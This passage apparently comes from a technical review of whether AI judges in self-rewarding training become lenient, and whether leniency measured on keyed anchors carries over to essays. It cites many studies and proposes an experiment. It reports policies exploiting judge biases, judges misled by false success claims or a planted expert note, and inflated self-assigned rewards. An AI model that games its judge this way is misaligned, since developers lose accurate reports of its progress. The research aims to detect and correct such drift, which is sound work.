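| Seeded scripts with agreed marks | Leniency relative to the agreed standard | Frozen anchors with keys or human grades | New ways of exploiting the judge |

Fresh anchors only partly fit the table. Comparing the answers with the key measures the policy's accuracy, as in a multiple-choice test, but the judge also grades the same answers without seeing the key. An exam board would get the same information if its essay markers also graded this year's worked solutions to a mathematics problem without being told the answer. Fresh anchors therefore give direct evidence of leniency, which multiple-choice questions cannot, but only on checkable work. Research on multiple-choice anchors doesn't show whether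 a judge that has become more lenient on worked solutions has also become more lenient on essays.

Testing organisations call the re-marking of old answers *trend scoring*. It compares two marking standards on the same written work, so it needs no assumption about how multiple-choice skill relates to writing. One reason to choose the old answers at random is to avoid the selection effects described earlier. Sykes and colleagues recommend mixing the old papers in with the new ones. Yen, Ochieng and colleagues, in *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, used re-marked first-year answers to adjust the results of an American state's reading and writing tests for changes in marking severity.

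Re-marking is expensive for exam boards, so Liao and colleagues tested a cheaper version in which only one marker re-marked the old answers. The exam normally has two markers for every written answer and an expert who settles large disagreements. With one marker, the overall error was between 0.27 and 0.41 points, within the half-point limit, but the linked scores tended to be too high for weak candidates and too low for strong ones. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the missing expert, who would have overruled some unusually low marks for strong candidates and some unusually high marks for weak ones. By analogy, a judge that normally grades each essay three times and averages the scores should do the same when it regrades the stored essays.

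Comparing equivalent groups of candidates is an alternative when re-marking isn't possible. Kim, Walker and McHale (2008), in *Comparisons Among Designs for Equating Constructed-Response Tests*, found that this gave about the same error as a re-marked anchor on tests made up entirely of written answers. Equivalent groups have the same average ability, so a difference in their average scores must come from the questions or the marking. A developer could likewise split a batch of essays at random between two judge versions, although having both grade every essay gives a more precise comparison.

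**Seeded scripts.** Seeds can show that a marker has been too lenient from the start, as well as that a marker's standard has changed. Researchers at Measurement Incorporated, a testing company, used them to follow marking in a large American school assessment from 2016 to 2018. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) reports that the marking of mathematics was relatively stable, while the marking of short answers in English became slightly more severe. For essays, markers became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others.

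Someone who monitored only the mathematics marking would have missed the changes in English. However, the drift changed students' final scores by an estimated total of less than one point, on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. Different people may also have marked the two subjects, whereas an AI judge is a single model, so its standards for mathematics and essays might be more closely linked.

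High agreement between markers doesn't rule out drift, because markers who all become more lenient together will still agree with one another. Other checks are therefore important too. On the operational version of the fifth-grade mathematics test, pairs of markers gave exactly the same mark to about 90% to 98% of answers. Sykes and colleagues cite this agreement, along with other quality checks, as a reason to believe a large rise in written scores was genuine.

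### Self-ratings in surveys

Self-rating is closer to self-generated reward than exam marking is, and survey researchers have tried to correct for leniency in it. People in different countries may mean different things when they say they have "some" influence over their government. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, therefore asked people to rate both themselves and imaginary people described in short *anchoring vignettes*. Everyone rated the same imaginary people, so differences in those ratings should reflect differences in standards. In one comparison, Chinese respondents rated their political influence higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed after the researchers adjusted for the vignette ratings.

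The adjustment depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people rate the vignettes by the same standard as they rate themselves. For a self-rewarding model, this would mean grading the stored anchors by the same standard as its own new essays, which is close to the carry-over assumption. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of a trait such as influence or health. The corresponding assumption for judges would fail if one judge version had memorised an anchor and another had not.

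Researchers can test response consistency when they have an objective measure of whatever people are rating. *Validating the Use of Anchoring Vignettes for the Correction of Response Scale Differences in Subjective Questions* (Van Soest, Delaney and colleagues, 2011) compares Irish students' ratings of their own drinking with how much they reported drinking. Correcting the ratings with vignettes brought the two measures closer together, which supports response consistency. *Slipping Anchor?* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues, 2011) reports less favourable results for mobility and cognitive functioning among older people in England. The data contradicted vignette equivalence for both. A strict test also rejected response consistency for both, although a weaker test did not reject it for cognitive functioning.

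The assumptions seem to hold for some subjects and not others, so a developer can't confirm them for every kind of work by testing just one. For essays, a set of careful human grades can stand in for an objective measure. If the judge's leniency on the anchors matches its leniency on a sample of human-graded essays, the developer has some reason to use the anchors for similar essays.

### School marks adjusted to an external exam

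Some school systems correct teachers' grading with a common exam. In New South Wales, Australia, final school results combine teachers' assessments with a statewide exam in the same subject. Some teachers grade more generously than others, so the authorities adjust each school's assessment marks to match the level of its students' exam marks. They keep the teacher's ranking of the students. This is called *statistical moderation*.

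Suppose two schools both report an average assessment mark of 80, but their students average 70 and 76 in the exam. After moderation, their average assessment marks become 70 and 76. This removes differences in leniency without re-marking the coursework, but it assumes that the two groups differ as much in coursework as in the exam. If the students at the first school are unusually good at long projects, moderation removes that advantage from their marks. A developer who rescaled self-assigned essay scores to match verified accuracy would make the same assumption with less justification, because the exam at least covers the same subject as the coursework.

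## Evidence from AI judges on whether a shift carries over to open-ended work

The assumption that a shift on verifiable tasks carries over to open-ended work may be safer for AI judges than for exam markers, because a single model often grades both mathematics and essays. Developers can measure a change in the judge itself by regrading stored essays, so they need the assumption most when a policy may be exploiting the judge. However, most of the available evidence concerns changed judges.

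### The case for carry-over

A judge's leniency can come from an instruction or habit that applies to everything it grades. In *SLMJury* (2026), a persona prompt told judges to "give partial credit" and not to penalise minor errors. Llama-3.1-8B then began to accept wrong solutions whose reasoning looked plausible, and its accuracy fell by about 10%. That prompt isn't specific to checkable work, so it would probably raise essay grades too. But the best judges hardly reacted. For example, Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by only 0.08% across six such personas.

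Judges may also share a tendency to believe claims of success in the work they grade. The judges in *OSReward* relied far more on a computer agent's own account of its work than on the screenshots, so they tended to pass failed runs that ended with a claim of success. The writer of an essay can likewise claim to have proved a point. If training made a judge more trusting in general, it would become more lenient on both kinds of work.

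Some evidence suggests that judges have stable traits of this sort. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had 13 judges decide whether requests to a chatbot were safe, then changed the definition of "unsafe" in two ways. Judges that changed more of their verdicts under one new definition also tended to change more under the other, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65 in three datasets. With only 13 judges, however, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.6 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. The study also measured how judges respond to instructions, which is a different trait from leniency.

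### The case against carry-over

When an AI judge grades a mathematics problem, it may work out the answer and reject anything that differs. An essay has no single correct answer, so the judge has to rely on its impression of the work, and training can change that impression without affecting the judge's arithmetic.

Suppose a judge solves 60% of the mathematical anchor problems and rejects every wrong answer to them. It judges answers to the other 40% by appearance and passes half of the wrong ones, so its false-acceptance rate is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. After training, it solves 80% of the problems but passes 80% of the wrong answers to the rest, so its false-acceptance rate falls to 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. The judge looks slightly stricter on the anchors, although it has become much more lenient towards work that it can only judge by appearance.

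This can easily happen when the judge and policy share weights, because training that improves the policy's mathematics may also improve the judge's. A developer can guard against it by reporting false acceptance separately for problems the judge can't solve on its own, which are the keyed tasks most like essays.

A policy rewarded for essays may also learn to exploit a judge's bias towards long introductions or a confident tone, which a short worked solution gives it little chance to use. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, give an idea of how much of human preference an answer key cannot capture. They tried to predict human choices in 42 tasks, such as which papers a conference accepted and which stories readers voted for. Programs and written rubrics together captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code,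 mathematics, journalism and law, but as little as 61% in fields such as creative writing and peer review. Programs alone captured less. Even in mathematics, 8% to 26% was beyond both. These figures describe preferences at one time, so they show that essay grading could drift separately, but not that it does.

The same influence can also affect one judge differently from task to task. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges a false note claiming that an expert had reviewed an agent's work and found that it had failed or succeeded. The judges could run code and inspect files, and automatic checks supplied the true result. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, and the share varied widely across five datasets. It seemed lower where the judge could run tests, although Brown and colleagues did not measure how checkable each dataset was.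 On four datasets, the note was more likely to make judges fail good work than pass bad work, while the reverse was true on the fifth, a set of software repairs. All five datasets had checkable outcomes, so a shift may not carry over reliably even from one kind of checkable work to another.

### Five changes of judge

The most detailed evidence comes from Zhang and Yang's *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They collected 348 research proposals based on machine-learning papers submitted to conferences between 2022 and 2026. Human reviewers had scored the papers and identified defects. Zhang and Yang used 48 proposals as anchors: 12 sound ones, 12 flawed ones and 24 chosen without regard to quality. They then compared old and new versions of several judges on the anchors and on 220 other proposals (300 for Mistral).

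The reference for these anchors is human opinion rather than an answer key, because no program can check whether a research proposal is sound. The comparison therefore shows whether a shift carries over from some open-ended work to other open-ended work of the same kind. That should happen more easily than a shift carrying over from mathematics to essays.

Zhang and Yang also ran a smaller test, much closer to a keyed task, with three of the judges. It used 48 pieces of Python code, half of them correct and half with a deliberately inserted bug. The table's unit is the standard deviation of the scores on each set. Positive numbers mean the new judge is stricter, and negative numbers mean it is more lenient.

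| Change of judge | Anchor proposals | Wider pool of proposals | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.30 | +0.11 | +0.19 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.65 | −0.45 | −0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | +0.45 | +0.73 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash to Pro | −0.42 | not tested | not tested |

Each of the four judges tested on both the anchors and the wider pool shifted in the same direction on both. The size of the shift carried over much less reliably. It matched closely for Qwen, but the anchors understated GPT-5.5's extra strictness by more than a third, and the confidence intervals (0.32 to 0.57 on the anchors, 0.64 to 0.82 on the wider pool) do not overlap. Gemma's intervals overlap, so its apparent fall from 0.30 on the anchors to 0.11 on the wider pool could be chance.

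The code results are less encouraging. Qwen became clearly more lenient on proposals but hardly changed on code, where the interval runs from −0.17 to +0.01. A developer using the code as anchors would probably have concluded that the judge was stable. Part of the contrast may arise because shifts are measured relative to the spread of scores. Qwen scored the buggy programs far below the correct ones, which widens that spread and makes the same shift in points look smaller. The test also had only 48 items and one grading prompt.

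Gemma's average combines shifts in opposite directions. When Zhang and Yang divided the pool into thirds by the reviewers' overall scores, the new version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third, but more lenient by 0.20 on the middle third and by 0.43 on the strongest. This looks like an improvement, because the new Gemma agreed with the reviewers' ranking of soundness better than any of the other five open models in the study, with a correlation of 0.59 against 0.29 to 0.35.

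But the measured shift now depends on the mix of anchors. It would be about +0.35 with 60% weak proposals and 20% from each of the other thirds, and about −0.14 with 60% strong proposals. A reference set of mostly wrong answers is a sensible choice for detecting leniency, but it would show a judge like this becoming stricter even while the judge gave good essays higher marks. Qwen, by contrast, became more lenient in every third.

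The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. Its average score had risen, but it had almost stopped distinguishing good proposals from bad ones. Its comments would not have revealed the problem, because they were still specific to each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked only for a list of defects, it also listed more for the flawed anchors than for the sound ones, so the fault lay in turning an assessment into a number. Rewording the grading prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread in scores, but left it at least 42% below the old version's.

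On code, the same new version was more lenient by 0.79 standard deviations, but it still separated correct programs from buggy ones about as well as its predecessor. Its most common score made up only 31% of all its code scores. A developer using code anchors would therefore have seen a lenient judge that they could correct by subtracting the shift. Subtraction would not have fixed the proposal scores, which had hardly any information left in them.

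The gap between versions might exist because the new judges knew more about the proposals' subjects. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same factual notes on each proposal. The notes narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, and irrelevant notes in the same format had at least as much effect. However, the factual notes covered only about 5% of the defects that reviewers had found, so better notes might have narrowed the gap more.

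A more lenient judge could also be reaching the same assessment but giving it a higher score. Zhang and Yang had another model compare the old and new judges' written reasons wherever a score had changed by at least one point. The assessment was essentially the same in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In most of the other cases, the judge had found different faults. Nobody checked the model's comparisons against human readings, but if they are right, a general tendency to approve explains less than half of the large changes.

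### A correction that failed elsewhere

Zhang and Yang also fitted a straight line that converts old scores to new ones, using 24 anchors, and applied it to other proposals. They had decided in advance that it should remove at least two-thirds of the average shift, but it made the shift larger for both judges they tried. Qwen's shift went from 0.18 standard deviations towards leniency to 0.20 towards strictness, and Gemma's grew from 0.06 to 0.74.

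Gemma's line shows what went wrong:

$$\text{new score} = 2.5 \times \text{old score} - 11.67.$$

The old Gemma had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to determine the slope. The line converts an old score of 7 to a plausible 5.8, but an old score of 4 to −1.7.

Anchors drawn at random from the pool did better for Qwen. The line typically removed 64% of the average shift with 24 anchors and 81% with 80, so representative anchors can correct most of the average shift for a judge like Qwen. For Gemma, even 80 random anchors removed only 25%. More anchors won't fix this, because the old judge barely told weak work from strong, and no rising line can then make weak work score lower and strong work score higher by the right amounts.

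The line was much less useful for individual proposals. Even when fitted to the whole pool, it explained under 8% of the variation in how far their scores moved. For Qwen, most of that variation was noise that no correction could have removed, because when both versions graded the pool a second time, the changes in individual scores correlated at only 0.25 with the first set. For Gemma the correlation was 0.81, so the changes were mostly repeatable and the line failed to capture them.

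Some corrections failed, but a flexible curve fitted to the anchors helped for GPT-5.5. On the wider pool, it cut disagreement over which proposals scored at least 6 from 33% to 19%.

### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang sort these failures into classes, each with its own remedy.

| Class | What happens to the scores | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | All scores move up or down, and the order stays the same | More than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions change | Adjust the scores using anchors |
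| Order | Some pieces of work overtake others | The versions agree on the ranking less than each agrees with itself | Have the new judge regrade everything, or keep the old judge |
| Resolution | Scores bunch together | Over half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed work score almost the same | Do not use the new judge |

A developer should check first for a loss of resolution, then for a change of order, and then for a change of origin. The whole check takes about 200 gradings. Around 24 anchors were enough for a judge that still works, provided they included both sound and flawed proposals. Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tried two of them on the GPT and DeepSeek judges, and both times the result was to adjust the scores.

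The classes overlap in practice. Zhang and Yang describe Qwen's shift as mainly a change of origin, but the two Qwen versions agreed with each other on the ranking slightly less than each agreed with itself. The same was true of the GPT versions on the anchors. The test for a change of order, if applied strictly, would have required regrading in both cases.

The classes help to show when carry-over could work. Zhang and Yang model a score as a weighted sum of the judge's assessments on several criteria, plus a constant. If only the constant changes, every piece of work moves by the same amount, and keyed anchors can measure it. If the weights change, the shift depends on the work. Suppose a judge used to give content and style equal weight, and now gives content 0.4 and style 0.6. The score changes by

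$$0.1 \times (\text{style} - \text{content}).$$

A worked solution that scores 4 for content and 5 for style gains 0.1 points, while a polished but thin essay that scores 4 for content and 9 for style gains 0.5. The anchors give the correct direction of the shift but understate its size for the essay by a factor of five.

Zhang and Yang also looked for such exploitation by having a separate model revise 40 proposals over six rounds, using a judge's comments. The scores rose by 0.30 standard deviations, but there was no clear sign that the revisions appealed only to that judge. The results rule out an effect of 0.26 or more. However, six rounds of mild revision apply far less pressure than a training run, and each grading started without the conversation history that inflated scores in Pan's essay experiment.

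### Whether skill at judging transfers

If learning to judge mathematics made a model a better judge of essays, that would suggest both rely on a common ability, which would make carry-over more likely. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges with reinforcement learning on pairs of answers where they knew which was better. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer reached the wrong result. For 17,000 chat prompts, it was a reply to a distorted version of the request. They then tested the judges on pairs with a verifiably correct answer and on pairs that people had ranked by preference.

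| Judge | Verifiable pairs, before and after | Human preferences, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 65.7%, 72.9% | 65.9%, 66.3% |
| Llama 8B | 54.7%, 59.2% | 56.4%, 60.3% |

The larger judge gained 7.2 points on verifiable pairs and almost nothing on human preferences, even though most of its training pairs came from chat. The smaller judge gained about equally on both. A weak judge may still need to learn general skills, such as comparing answers carefully, that a stronger one already has. Because the training mixed both kinds of task, the experiment can't show what training on mathematics alone would have done.

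Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, come closer to training on mathematics alone. They trained a small model on 30 competition problems without answer keys. They rewarded answers that agreed with the majority of the model's own attempts and added a bonus based on how its uncertainty varied along the solution. The model's accuracy at judging critiques rose by 1.24 points, a small gain that concerns whether answers are right rather than how good an essay is.

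Upgrading to a larger or newer judge doesn't consistently help either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges on four datasets and found that none was best on all of them. Going from the smallest to the largest of four Qwen3 models raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on deliberately misleading pairs but lowered it from 60% to 53% on technical answers, though with only 200 examples that drop could be chance. Of 18 single-step upgrades, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a statistically robust gain, and only on two of the datasets.

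Alloula and colleagues found a similar pattern for safety, where a judge's accuracy on one dataset did not significantly predict its accuracy on another. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the best judge on requests containing recent slang and one of the worst on requests in four other languages. Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked first in Korean and seventh in Japanese.

These results weaken the idea of a single judging ability, but they are only indirect evidence about leniency. A uniform shift in scores doesn't change pairwise accuracy, and a judge that grades essays poorly could still become more lenient on essays and sums at the same rate.

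### An experiment that would settle it

No published experiment seems to have tracked a self-rewarding judge on both keyed tasks and human-graded essays in the same training run. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides partial evidence. Policies trained on open-ended work with an ordinary judge received rising scores from that judge and falling scores from a stronger one. But the stronger judge was also a model, and the comparison had no keyed tasks to anchor it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* followed the same models as both writers and judges, but only on stories. After training, its judges could still tell which of two stories was better, but asking them which was more creative no longer gave useful answers, so training can affect a judge's answers to even closely related questions differently.

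In a direct test, the experimenter would first make a judge lenient by a known amount, then train a policy on its own essay scores.

To vary a judge's leniency, the experimenter fine-tunes copies of it on grades that are left unchanged, raised by half a standard deviation or raised by a full one. Some copies learn only from essays, some only from worked solutions and some from both. The essay-only copies matter most because they imitate self-rewarding training on essays, where leniency would begin in the essay grading and would have to be detected with the keyed anchors.

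Prompting is an easier way to make judges lenient. For example, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave judges of medical and scientific answers conservative, neutral and permissive decision rules in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. But judges may not follow such instructions. When Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of "unsafe", their judges changed about 5% of verdicts on one dataset, although the new definitions required changing more than 15%. The experimenter should therefore confirm that grades rose. The experiment should also include a neutral rewording as a control, because irrelevant notes alone shifted Zhang and Yang's results by 0.11 to 0.17 standard deviations.

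Each copy then grades 450 stored essays and 450 stored solutions, matched so that the original judge gave both sets similar grades. In Zhang and Yang's Qwen data, the changes in individual scores had a standard deviation about three-quarters as large as that of the scores themselves. On that basis, the standard error of the difference between the two average shifts is

$$0.75 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{450} + \frac{1}{450}} = 0.05 \text{ standard deviations}.$$

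The experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.14. If the shifts are truly equal, it would have about the same chance of showing that they agree to within 0.15. This stage needs hardly any human grading, because each piece of work is compared with itself.

The second stage trains a policy to test for exploitation, so it does need human graders. Inflation can appear in some runs and not in others, as it did with Zhou's Gemma policy, so a reasonable design has ten runs, five from each of two model families.

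1. At the start, the two untrained policies write 500 essays each, plus 500 worked solutions to problems with hidden keys.
2. At three later checkpoints, each of the ten policies writes 100 new essays and 100 new solutions.
3. The current judge and a stored copy of the original judge grade everything without seeing the keys.
4. People grade the same work on the same scale without knowing which checkpoint it came from. For the solutions, they have the key.

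Human grades are the reference for both kinds of work, so the two shifts in leniency are in the same unit. The design produces 8,000 pieces of work, which take about 1,300 hours to grade at ten minutes each.

If judge and human grades have the same spread and correlate at 0.5, roughly as in Sunkavalli's essay data, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1. Pooling the runs at one checkpoint gives a standard error of $\sqrt{4/1000} = 0.063$ for the gap between the essay shift and the solution shift. If the true gap also varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error rises to 0.089, and the experiment can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.25 or larger.

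In Zhou's self-play experiment, the rise in false acceptance from 65% to 91% amounts to about 0.9 standard deviations if the judge's impressions follow a normal curve. The design could easily distinguish full carryover of a shift that size from none, but not 90% carryover from 100%.

The clearest refutation of carry-over would be leniency on essays rising by half a standard deviation or more while leniency on solutions stays within 0.2 of where it began. Keyed anchors would then miss the problem they were supposed to detect. A large shift on solutions with none on essays would also count against carry-over. A developer who adjusted essay scores for that shift would mark down essays that deserved their scores.

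The two shifts might instead occur together, but in a ratio that depends on the cause. If a permissive prompt raised essay and solution grades equally, but training on essays raised essay grades three times as much as solution grades, a developer who didn't know the cause couldn't estimate one shift from the other. The anchors could still serve as an alarm, but even if all ten runs became lenient on essays and the anchors triggered a warning every time, the true rate of missed warnings could be as high as one in four.

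The experimenter should also analyse solutions to problems the judge can solve unaided separately from solutions to problems it can't. If the shift on essays matches only the shift on problems the judge can't solve, carry-over would hold just for that kind of problem, and developers would know to use keyed tasks of that kind as anchors.

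## Correcting the reward without spoiling the check

A developer whose judge has become lenient can adjust the reported scores or retrain the judge. Adjusting the scores takes only arithmetic, but the policy keeps learning from the same verdicts. Retraining can improve the verdicts, but if it uses the anchors that revealed the problem, they may no longer be a reliable check on the judge.

### Working back from the pass rate

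Solving the earlier equation for the pass rate gives the policy's accuracy:

$$EM = \frac{p - F}{T - F}.$$

The corrected pass rate is the observed pass rate minus the false-acceptance rate, divided by the discrimination. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it, for example, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges.

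The developer already knows the accuracy on tasks with an answer key, so the formula is useful for answers without one. The developer then has to use the values of $T$ and $F$ measured on answers that have a key. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the share of right answers differs between the two sets, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

In Zhou's self-play experiment, the error rates changed. After training, the pass rate was 0.918 and the true accuracy about 0.20. With the rates from before training, the formula gives

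$$\frac{0.918 - 0.651}{0.313} = 0.85.$$

With the rates from after training, it gives

$$\frac{0.918 - 0.906}{0.059} = 0.20.$$

The second result has to be right, because the 0.918 follows from those same rates. In practice the developer would only have estimates, and dividing by 0.059 multiplies any sampling error in the pass rate by 17. With 1,319 answers, a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points in the pass rate becomes 25 points in the estimated accuracy. Errors in the rates have a similar effect. Measuring false acceptance as 0.896 instead of 0.906 would have given an estimated accuracy of 0.32.

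Lee and colleagues combine these errors in one formula. With $n$ judged answers, $m_0$ wrong anchors and $m_1$ right ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(T-F)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-EM)^2 F(1-F)}{m_0} + \frac{EM^2\, T(1-T)}{m_1}\right].$$

Suppose the true accuracy is 20% and only the false-acceptance rate is uncertain. The number of wrong anchors needed for a margin of 5 percentage points then depends heavily on the judge:

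| Judge | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Error multiplied by | Wrong anchors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example from Lee and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 570 |
| Zhou's judge before self-play | 0.964 | 0.651 | 3.2 | 2,300 |
| Zhou's judge after self-play | 0.965 | 0.906 | 17 | 24,000 |

When people have to supply the labels, it may be better to skip the judge. Lee and colleagues compared using a fixed number of human labels to measure a judge's error rates with using them to grade the answers directly. For a judge that is equally reliable on right and wrong answers, measuring the judge can be more precise only if its discrimination exceeds about 0.71, even when its verdicts cost nothing. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval,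 an easier benchmark.

A judge's error rates measured on another model's answers are no safer to use than rates measured on an earlier checkpoint. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. One judge, Mistral Large, had a discrimination of 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's. In the same case study, using one set of error rates for both models gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate one. In Fiedler's simulations, when discrimination was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

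Correcting the reward works if the judge can still tell right answers from wrong ones and the developer has measured its error rates on current answers of the same kind. If the judge can now barely tell them apart, the share of answers it passes hardly depends on how many are correct. The developer then needs a different judge or a different way of judging, such as having the judge solve the problem first.

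### Correcting with a human-graded sample

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the judge's average without borrowed error rates. The judge grades all the answers, people grade a small random sample of them, and the developer adjusts the judge's overall average by the difference between the two on that sample. Suppose the judge gives 10,000 essays an average of 7.5. On a random 200 of them, the judge's average is 7.4 and the human average is 6.2. The judge's average is 1.2 points too high on the sample, so the developer subtracts 1.2 from 7.5 to get a corrected average of 6.3 for all the essays.

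A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight $\lambda$ that depends on how informative its grades are:

$$6.2 + \lambda\,(7.5 - 7.4).$$

A weight of 1 gives the same 6.3, and a weight of 0 gives the human average alone. A judge that no longer distinguishes good essays from bad does little harm, because its weight falls towards zero. In Fiedler's simulations, the 95% intervals from this method contained the true value close to 95% of the time, however weak the judge was.

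*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a paper on a software library for such estimates, states that the method assumes the graded sample and the remaining answers come from the same population and the judge is fixed. The graded sample therefore can't consist of essays that people graded at an earlier checkpoint, or of mathematics problems with a key. The developer has to pay for new human grades at every checkpoint that matters, but the resulting estimate for essays does not rely on the carry-over assumption.

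### Leniency that cancels out in training

Correcting the average makes the progress chart more accurate, but it may not change what the policy learns. In GRPO, the training method introduced earlier, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the judge adds 1.5 points to every answer, the mean also rises by 1.5 and the advantages stay the same. Doubling every reward changes nothing either, because the standard deviation doubles too.

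So applying the correction formula to each reward would have no effect, because subtracting $F$ and dividing by $T - F$ shifts and scales all the rewards equally, as does the mean/sigma linking described earlier. Some methods, including the one in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. With these methods, adding a constant to every reward still has no effect, but a judge that spreads its scores more widely produces larger updates.

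Uneven leniency does affect training. Suppose four answers to the same prompt deserve 4, 5, 6 and 7 points:

| Deserved score | Advantage with accurate grading | Advantage if every answer gains 1.5 points | Advantage if only the weakest answer gains 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.34 | −1.34 | +0.90 |
| 5 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −1.51 |
| 6 | +0.45 | +0.45 | −0.30 |
| 7 | +1.34 | +1.34 | +0.90 |

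In the last column, leniency averages 0.75 points, half as much as in the column before it. Yet training now reinforces the worst answer as strongly as the best and discourages the second-best. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that, in general, the error left after subtracting the mean is each answer's own grading error minus the group's average error.

Random errors, which the policy can't exploit, do less harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added random errors to rewards based on unit tests. The best average test score during training was 0.892 when 5% of right answers failed and 5% of wrong ones passed, and 0.869 when both rates were 30%. Each figure comes from a single run. The policy in the table above could do much more damage if it learned what earned the weakest answer its extra 3 points.

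Even uniform leniency matters once scores reach the top of the scale or the judge turns them into pass/fail verdicts. If $k$ of $G$ answers pass, the size of GRPO's update for that prompt is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). With eight answers, this is 0.50 if four pass, 0.33 if seven pass and zero if all pass. At the pass rates in Zhou's experiment, all eight answers would pass in 7% of groups before self-play and 50% after, if verdicts were independent. Real verdicts on the same prompt tend to agree, so the shares would probably be higher. When all eight answers pass, the policy learns nothing from the judge. Any penalty for moving away from a reference model still has an effect, as *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out.

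A single average over the anchors therefore can't show whether drift is affecting training. A developer should store several answers to each anchor task, some right and some wrong, and track how often the judge scores a wrong answer above a right one. Like the image judge's AUC, this rate doesn't change when all the scores shift by the same amount.

### Retraining the judge on checkable work

When the judge ranks answers wrongly, the developer has to change the judge. Kimi K2's developers update theirs continually, using the policy's answers to verifiable tasks, to keep its standards in step with the policy. According to their technical report, the judge first learns from preference data and then compares pairs of the model's own answers against written rubrics.

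The report's description of these updates doesn't include the critic's accuracy before and after them on either kind of work. Kimi K2 ranked first among open models on a public leaderboard in July 2025, based on more than 3,000 user votes, but that result reflects all of its training, not just these updates.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of their judge, which grades answers to questions about images using a separate list of criteria for each question. They trained it on about 18,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 others. The share of criteria it handled correctly rose from 71.7% before training to 95.0% after. On criteria that call for judgment, the share given the right credit rose from 77.0% to 93.1%.

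This is weaker evidence for carry-over than it seems. The training included criteria that call for judgment, with the median of several stronger models' scores as the correct credit, so the judge may just have learned to imitate those models. Supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning reached 94.3% and 91.4%, so the verifiable reward added little. Part of the overall gain also came from the judge following instructions better, since before training it often chose the wrong checking procedure.

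A different approach rewards the critic for the effect of its advice. In Li, Jiang and colleagues' *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), the policy attempts a task, the critic explains what went wrong, and the policy tries again. The critic's reward depends on how much an external score improves between the attempts. Across four environments, including online shopping and simulated science experiments, this raised a small model's average score to 77.9, compared with 70.6 for ordinary GRPO. When the researchers froze the critic, its advice became less useful as the policy's mistakes changed. That is a reason not to freeze every judge permanently, although this critic could not raise its own reward by becoming lenient, because the reward depended on an external score.

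Open-ended work has no such outside score. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, trained a critic and a writer together on creative writing and research reports. Another model rated whether each piece of the critic's advice addressed a real weakness, whether the writer followed it, and whether that aspect of the text improved. The writer's score on the benchmark WritingBench rose from 72.3 to 76.7. However, models supplied both the critic's reward and the benchmark scores, so any leniency they shared would have looked like progress.

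### Rubrics with checkable and judged criteria

Many tasks are partly checkable. For example, a program can verify that a medical answer states the right dose, but not that it explains the risks clearly. Yu and colleagues therefore choose how to grade each criterion separately. For a checkable criterion, a language model copies the relevant value out of the answer without access to the target value, and a program compares the two values. The language model judges the remaining criteria itself.

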